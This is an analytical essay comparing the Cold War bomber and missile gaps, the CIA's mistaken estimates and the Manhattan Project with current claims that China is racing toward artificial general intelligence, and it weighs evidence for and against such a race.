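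The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, provided better evidence that summer. The CIA (1992), in its history of the aircraft, records eight flights over the Soviet bloc between 20 June and 10 July, five of them over the Soviet Union itself. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bisons, but the photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed none. The aircraft might have been elsewhere, but 100 large bombers are hard to hide. The White House used the pictures to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s, the American equivalent.

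President Eisenhower could not reveal that his evidence on Soviet bombers came from U-2 photographs. When the CIA issued lower figures in November, some members of Congress who had never heard of the U-2 suspected that either the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get money or the White House had lowered the new ones to save it. The secrecy also kept the photographs from many CIA analysts. Congress had already voted the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested for that year.

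The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in their long-range air force. The United States built 744 B-52s and about 2,000 of the smaller B-47s, many of which it based within reach of the Soviet Union.

### Sputnik and the missile forecasts

On 26 August 1957 the Soviets announced that they had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On 4 October they used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Americans did not manage a full-range test of their own ICBM until late 1958, and nobody had a defence against such missiles.

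A month after Sputnik, a committee of businessmen, scientists and former officials gave Eisenhower a secret study known as the Gaither Report, after the committee's first chairman, Rowan Gaither. The committee warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It recommended raising the planned American force from 80 ICBMs to 600 and spending about $44 billion more over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this, but the gist soon leaked to the newspapers. In December the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets were giving their missiles extremely high priority, and perhaps running a crash programme.

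By August 1959 there was some evidence that the Soviets were not running a crash ICBM programme. A panel of outside experts had expected them to test 20 to 30 more ICBMs after November 1958, and had seen only 15. The panel decided that the pace was "deliberate", but still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

Such forecasts continued for two more years. The table's February 1960 figures and the later count of what the Soviets actually had come from Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA documents and studies. A CIA official's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the agencies' forecasts from later in 1960.

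| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | most agencies | 140 to 200 | 350 to 450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| Later in 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Later in 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Later in 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| September 1961 | most agencies | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
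| Later count | | 4 | 91 |

John F. Kennedy, then a senator, had been warning about a missile gap since 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower's own defence secretary had supported the claim in 1959, when he told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States. In January 1960 the next defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators found this suspicious. Lyndon Johnson, who later became Kennedy's running mate, called in Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, and demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed.

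Dulles went back to his agency angry and ordered a new search for the missiles. By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and, apart from the Soviet test range, found none it could call even probable. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, had worked out from what American contractors told him that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody had seen any sign of work on that scale. But spy planes had not covered much of the country, and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months to avoid provoking the Soviets. The flights ended for good in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a plane.

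Satellites settled the argument. The first fully successful mission of the Corona satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Soviet generals thought their first ICBM was a failure. In September the agencies cut their figure for Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). The Soviets actually had four, and the United States about 40.

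The same analysts also correctly forecast that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963. The actual number was 91. They counted the missile complexes under construction, added those the Soviets might begin by the end of the year, and assumed eight launchers at each. The low estimate was eight complexes plus the 10 launchers already in place, or 74 launchers. The high estimate was twelve complexes plus 25 launchers, or 121. The method worked because a site took about 18 months or more to build, so any site ready by mid-1963 had to be visible by the end of 1961.

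### Why the forecasts were too high

Before Corona, analysts had so little information that they mostly forecast what Soviet factories could produce. The low end of the February 1960 forecast was roughly what one missile plant could make, and the high end was what two could make. Forecasting this way would have been reasonable if the Soviets had wanted as many missiles as possible. But their first ICBM was clumsy and needed an enormous launch site, and in about 1958 they decided to deploy very few and wait for a better one. The Americans mistook continued Soviet testing for a sign that the Soviets were about to deploy the missile in large numbers.

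Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a study that June. Khrushchev later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By September 1961 the agencies could see that he had been running his foreign policy "from a position of less strength" than he had implied, in the words of the State Department's published text.

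The Air Force, which would get most of the money for new bombers and ICBMs, made the highest forecasts, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, made the lowest. The Air Force also had its own list of suspected launch sites and withheld the supporting evidence from the other agencies until the committee in charge, which an Air Force colonel chaired, formally demanded the evidence. When the search found no missiles, the Air Force concluded that the searchers were missing them and raised its forecast, while most other agencies lowered theirs.

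But self-interest explains only part of the error. The CIA had no missiles to buy, and its forecast of 150 launchers for 1961 was still nearly 40 times too high. Even the Army and Navy expected 50. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence but forecast Soviet ICBMs better, because they started from different assumptions about what the Soviets wanted. Their forecasts of shorter-range missiles were poor, though, so their method was not better in general.

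US intelligence agencies also underestimated the Soviet medium-range missile force. By September 1961 the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, most of them aimed at Western Europe, and the agencies admitted that Moscow seemed to want more of them than they had thought. The Soviets were building medium-range missiles quickly, but not missiles that could reach the United States.

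### What followed from the mistakes

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. Kennedy enlarged the missile programme anyway. The main new weapon was the Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM that could wait in an underground silo and launch within minutes. The Air Force wanted about 3,000 of them, while some of Kennedy's advisers thought several hundred would be enough. By 1967 the United States had 1,000.

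McNamara conceded in a speech that year that, with better information about Soviet plans, "we simply would not have needed to build as large a nuclear arsenal". He still thought the decision was justified, given what he knew in 1961. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because he settled the size of the force after the September 1961 estimate. By then Congress and the Air Force expected a large programme, and continuing it was politically easier.

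The discovery that the Soviets were weak also created dangers. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, worked out how a small surprise attack might destroy most of the Soviet long-range force. Kennedy did not pursue it. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets had used. He meant to reassure America's allies and deter Khrushchev, who had just withdrawn his deadline for a settlement over Berlin, but the speech also publicly exposed Khrushchev's bluffing.

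The following spring Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The plan called for 40 launchers, when he had only 38 that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The only missiles he had in quantity were medium-range, and these could hit American cities from Cuba. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but also that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. The timing fits the view that Gilpatric's speech helped push him to do it. However, Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, and he was also angry about American missiles in Turkey, so we can't know whether he would have kept missiles out of Cuba if Gilpatric hadn't given the speech.

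The later Soviet build-up had a similar mixture of causes. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told the American negotiator John McCloy, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again." By the time of SALT I, the Soviets had more ICBM launchers than the Americans. But they had approved one of the main new missiles in 1962, before the crisis, and American analysts believed in 1961 that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as it had a good enough design. American superiority and the Soviet humiliation in Cuba probably made the build-up larger and faster, but they did not start it.

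### Whether the extra forces did any good

Defenders of the American programme can argue that the mistake was lucky. In the late 1950s the United States relied on bombers that sat in the open on a few dozen bases, and a surprise attack might have destroyed many of them. Minuteman missiles in silos and Polaris missiles on submarines gave it a secure second-strike capability, so a president in a crisis did not have to launch early for fear of losing everything. The Soviets did eventually build a large missile force, and the Americans were ready for it. Kroenig's finding that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win a crisis would also support their case, since Kennedy had a huge advantage in October 1962.

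Twenty years after the Cuban missile crisis, six of Kennedy's advisers, including McNamara and Gilpatric, said in a joint statement that American superiority in conventional forces around Cuba had mattered far more than its nuclear superiority. Other participants, including the senior official Paul Nitze, disagreed.

The argument is a good defense of the type of weapon but a poor defense of the number. A few hundred missiles in silos and submarines would have survived a Soviet attack as surely as a thousand did, and would have looked less like preparation for a first strike. The United States could also tolerate the mistake of building too many missiles, because there was little risk that they would turn on it. People who fear losing control of a superintelligence cannot say the same of building one too soon.

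### Running against nobody

Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2022 that the missile gap was the second American race against an opponent who was not racing. The first was the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged Roosevelt to act because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1942, when the Americans were just getting started, the German government decided against a large bomb programme because it could not deliver a weapon in time for the war and would have used up scarce labour and materials.

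Belfield thinks the main result in both cases was to bring a dangerous technology into the world sooner. He guesses that the atomic bomb might otherwise have arrived about ten years later, after Stalin's death, when an agreement to control it would have been easier to reach. He suggests the ICBM might have arrived about five years later. He admits the scientists were arguably right to start the Manhattan Project, given what they knew at the time.

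Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, learned late in 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb project, and left. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. The others had joined to build a bomb before Hitler did, but they stayed after he was no longer a competitor. The American missile programme did not shrink in 1961 either, when the missile gap turned out not to exist. This suggests that people who work on a crash programme soon find other reasons to continue it.

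Secrecy helped both mistakes last. The young analyst Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND, which advised the Air Force, and worked 70-hour weeks reading classified forecasts of Soviet missiles. He and a colleague did not bother with the generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Ellsberg later believed that his access to secrets had misled him, since the secrets were wrong and outsiders could not check them. Belfield sees the same sense of mission among people who worry about AI, and fears that they will persuade themselves of an "AGI gap" and call for a crash programme to close it.

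A government that doubts whether its rival is running can put the choice roughly as follows. If *p* is the chance that the rival is running, and racing is sure to prevent defeat, then it should race when

*p* × loss from being beaten > (1 − *p*) × cost of racing for nothing.

If being beaten would do 100 units of harm and racing needlessly would do 10, a country should race whenever *p*, the probability that its rival is racing, is above about 9 percent. This low threshold makes the 1941 decision defensible. Good intelligence is valuable because it can lower *p* from 50 percent to almost nothing. But if a needless race would provoke the rival or produce a technology nobody can control, it might do 50 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 33 percent. Belfield's case is therefore strongest when the race itself is dangerous.

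The Soviet bomb of 1949 is the best counterexample to the missile gap. Stalin really was racing to build a bomb, and he tested one about four years before the CIA thought likely. Americans underestimated the Soviets in 1949 and overestimated them in the late 1950s, both times with few facts. Groves had expected the Soviets to move slowly because their country was poor, while a decade later the Air Force expected them to move as fast as their factories allowed. Someone who remembers only the missile gap will worry too little about the next rival who really is racing, just as people who remembered 1949 may have been too ready to believe in a Soviet crash programme in 1957.

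But 1949 supports Belfield in one respect. Stalin ordered his crash programme only after Hiroshima, and his first bomb was a close copy of an American one. So the Soviet Union was racing in 1949 largely because the United States had raced first. The case shows that a government cannot safely assume its rival will not race, and that racing can create the competitor it was meant to beat.

### Whether China is racing

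In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style AI programme, the kind of appeal Belfield had feared. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence, but critics complained that the commission offered hardly any evidence of this. Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later that the recommendation had so far had little influence on American military or industrial policy, which still aimed at a general technological advantage.

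In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that solved reasoning problems almost as well as OpenAI's best public model, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

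Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik was better than he probably intended. Sputnik was a real achievement, but it showed only that the Soviets could build a powerful rocket, and Americans took it as evidence that the Soviets would build hundreds. R1 proved that Chinese engineers could train a very good model cheaply. It did not show that China had the chips to overtake the United States, or that its government was trying to build a superintelligence. The $6 million figure also left out the cost of the chips, the staff and the earlier experiments.

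Some evidence does point towards a race. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. In February 2025, Alibaba had announced plans to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years. The state-owned Bank of China also promised the AI industry one trillion yuan (about $137 billion) over five years, though that covers everything from chips to robots.

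There are also some signs that China is becoming more secretive about AI. In 2025 newspapers reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Ferguson quotes a 2026 article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for "special protection of national strategic assets" as well as more research into the risks of frontier technologies. These signs could mean that Beijing now sees its AI companies as it sees its weapons laboratories, or only that it is worried about spies.

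Ferguson treats the race between the superpowers as a fact. He argues mainly from China's weaker position, which he thinks must make Beijing afraid. Beijing may well be afraid, but frightened governments don't all respond by racing. The Soviets were frightened in 1958 and still decided to wait for a better missile. Ferguson also notes that China is ahead in electricity generation, in the speed at which it builds data centres, and in supplies of gallium and germanium. These advantages would help China to race, but treating them as evidence that it is racing would repeat the mistake of the analysts of 1956 and 1960, who inferred what the Soviets would do from what they could do.

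In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought it far from clear that China was racing to build superintelligence. They did not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wanted to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which would gain from lighter rules and more public money, as the Air Force gained from the missile gap.

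Chinese policy documents mostly support them. In August 2025 the government launched its "AI Plus" plan for factories, hospitals, schools and public services, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential use by 2027. At a Politburo meeting that April, Xi Jinping had stressed practical applications and self-reliance in chips, and the party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 repeated the emphasis. Chinese companies also still give away many of their best models, which would be strange if they were sprinting in secret.

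Public documents are weaker evidence than they look, because a government running a secret programme would publish the same ones. Physical evidence is better. Inlow asked what a force of 500 missiles would require, and the same question can be asked about AI. A Chinese attempt to overtake the American laboratories would need far more chips than Huawei makes and much larger data centres than any known in China. Satellites would probably reveal data centres of that size. But a country could still hide part of a programme in rented foreign data centres, or need much less computing power after a discovery that nobody else had made and that satellites could not detect.

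On this evidence, several Chinese companies are racing to keep up and would like to reach superintelligence, while the state seems to care more about spreading AI through the economy, which may be a race of its own. The Soviets neglected ICBMs but kept building missiles that could reach Western Europe. Similarly, an American government that watched only for superintelligence could miss Chinese progress in military drones or hacking.

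The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly relaxed its chip controls, even allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China under some conditions. They fear that talk of a race could push China to start racing.

Beijing could change course quickly. Stalin's example suggests that the most likely trigger would be a frightening demonstration of American power, such as a cyberattack with a model like Mythos. American officials should then get some warning, because data centres, like missile sites, take months or years to build. Officials could count the data centres under construction, as analysts counted Soviet missile sites in September 1961. They would get much less warning if China could run a stolen American model on the chips it already had.
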